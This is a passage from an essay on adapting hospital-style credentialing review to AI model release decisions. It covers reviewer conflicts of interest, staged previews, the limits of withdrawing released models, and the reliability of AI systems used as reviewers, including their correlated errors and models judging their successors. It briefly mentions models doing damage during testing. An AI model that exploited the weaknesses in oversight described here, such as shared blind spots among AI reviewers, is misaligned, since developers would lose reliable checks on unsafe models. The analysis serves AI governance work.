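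If this account is right, the final stage failed. It is unclear whether the monitoring these employees wanted would have prevented the attack, or whether OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group ever saw the emails. If executives had been required to answer each objection in writing, in a record that outsiders could later read, they might have hesitated to give the release date as their only reason, though they would still have been free to disagree.

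The attack also showed that a model can do harm before it is approved for release, whereas a surgeon applying to a hospital does not harm its patients while the committee reviews her file. These models did damage during testing, so a committee that met only before public release would have been too late. Ziosi and colleagues note that far less is known about how developers approve models for internal use than about how they approve public releases.

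Many of the people who could object also have money at stake. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, his shares in the company were worth about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his wealth, according to JL. If a reviewer with that many shares got a model shelved, and this lowered the company's value by 1 percent, the reviewer would lose about $17,000. Kokotajlo was willing to give up all his shares rather than sign an agreement not to criticize the company. (OpenAI later said it would drop these agreements.) But a review process should not depend on finding people willing to do that. An AI developer could pay its safety reviewers a fixed salary, as the European bank paid its risk managers.

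An independent board could also provide some opposition. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation controls the company and has a duty to put its mission ahead of profit. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, an unsigned campaign page, only two of the foundation's 11 board members do not also sit on the company's board.

### Releasing a model in stages

Hospitals can let a surgeon start work under supervision while they finish reviewing her. AI developers do something similar when they give a new model to a few users first. In 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of organizations, which could use it to find and fix security flaws before attackers had anything as powerful. According to LBC, an Anthropic executive later told British MPs that Mythos was finding tens of thousands of vulnerabilities a month.

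The final decision seems to have worked well here, because Anthropic found an option between releasing the model to everyone and withholding it. Outsiders cannot tell how much the review process contributed. Internal critics may have argued for the restriction, or the chief executive may have wanted it from the start. Nobody can count the attacks the restriction prevented, or the useful work others could have done with the model.

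OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra, its first model with Critical hacking abilities. It delayed parts of the model's development and release by several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, then limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. For GPT-5.6, Altman told staff that the US government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview, according to Business Today's *OpenAI's next flagship AI model faces launch delay* (2026). This gave part of the decision to a party that does not profit from the release, though it is unclear what standard the government applied.

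Staged release is the best answer to the feedback problem for fairly common faults. If a serious fault appears once in every 10,000 sessions and 1,000 testers each use the model 30 times, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one of them encounters it. If the fault appears once in a million sessions, the chance is only 3 percent.

A preview works much less well for detecting the risk of deliberate misuse, because developers choose testers they trust, who do not try to build weapons. A preview without incidents is therefore poor evidence that the model will be safe once criminals can use it. Developers can partly make up for this by paying experts to attack the safeguards during the preview.

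Temporary privileges also protect patients because the hospital can withdraw them. OpenAI and Anthropic told the British committee that they would act if the security services brought them convincing evidence that a model was dangerous. But both explained that they cannot always switch a model off when another company is hosting it, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. If a developer publishes the model for anyone to download, or someone steals it, the developer may be unable to withdraw it. Before agreeing to a limited release, the review committee should therefore ask who will be able to run the model and how the company would stop them.

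### AI systems as reviewers

If experts are scarce and deadlines are short, a developer might want AI systems to do some of the reviewing, because they can read thousands of pages overnight and don't own shares in the company. It is less clear whether they would judge a release well.

If one AI reviewer judges poorly, adding more might not help much. If each reviewer were right 60 percent of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote of eleven would be right about 75 percent of the time. But Li and Hai measured a correlation of about 0.6 between open-weight models from different families, and at that level even an infinitely large committee would be right only about 63 percent of the time.

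AI systems may be more useful for narrower jobs, such as checking whether each claim in a risk report matches the test data. People would still make the decision, as radiologists did in the Swedish breast screening trial.

AI reviewers might also check less carefully when they work in a team, as the nurses in Westbrook and colleagues' simulation seemed to do in pairs. A developer that uses several AI reviewers should probably make each responsible for a particular part of the file.

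One advantage of AI reviewers over committees is that a developer can test them on hundreds of practice files in an afternoon, with and without the recommender's opinion, to find out which faults they miss. The developer should do this before relying on them and again whenever it changes the model. It should be especially careful about letting a model review its own successor, because models trained in similar ways may share the fault the review is meant to find.

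### Is it worth doing?

There is a good case that documented committee review would have helped in most of these episodes with very little extra work. A decision record for the GPT-4o update could have listed the testers' unease as evidence against the release and named someone to investigate it. The committee would have recorded the warnings about monitoring as a dissent, along with the executives' answer. An auditor could later have read both without knowing what happened next and judged whether the answer was adequate. Nobody needs to know the probability of a catastrophe to take these steps.

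A false rejection is also usually less serious for a model than for a surgeon, because the developer can fix the model and resubmit it, which may delay release by a few weeks. In the earlier example, a second stage was worthwhile if a false approval was at least 8 times as bad as a false rejection, or about 20 times when the reviewers shared a blind spot. For a model that might help someone kill thousands of people, the ratio is surely far higher, so even a fairly weak second stage would be worth having.

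The main argument against transfer is that a committee inside an AI company could be weaker than the arithmetic implies and still make everyone feel safer. The Nimrod's safety case gave the same kind of false reassurance. The committee's members would probably read the same test results, own shares in the company and want to keep working with the people whose model they are judging. They may also meet only days before a planned launch.

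To apply the earlier numbers, suppose each reviewer misses 30 percent of unsafe models overall, and a fifth of unsafe models look fine in the company's own tests, so every internal reviewer approves them. A majority vote of three internal reviewers then misses about 23 percent of unsafe models. If one internal reviewer and one outsider with separate evidence must both approve, they miss only 9 percent, provided their errors are independent. They also hold back 19 percent of safe models, compared with about 3 percent for the three insiders. That is a real drawback, but a tolerable one if most of those models come out a few weeks later. A developer with a limited budget should therefore pay for separate tests and an outside reviewer who can refuse approval before adding more of its own staff to the committee.

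This does not help once a dangerous model is beyond anyone's control, so the committee should require more agreement for releases it cannot undo. By the earlier arithmetic, a panel of three should switch from a majority to unanimity once a false approval is more than about 24 times as harmful as a false rejection. The panel could therefore approve a closely monitored preview by two votes to one, but require all three votes before the company lets anyone download the model.
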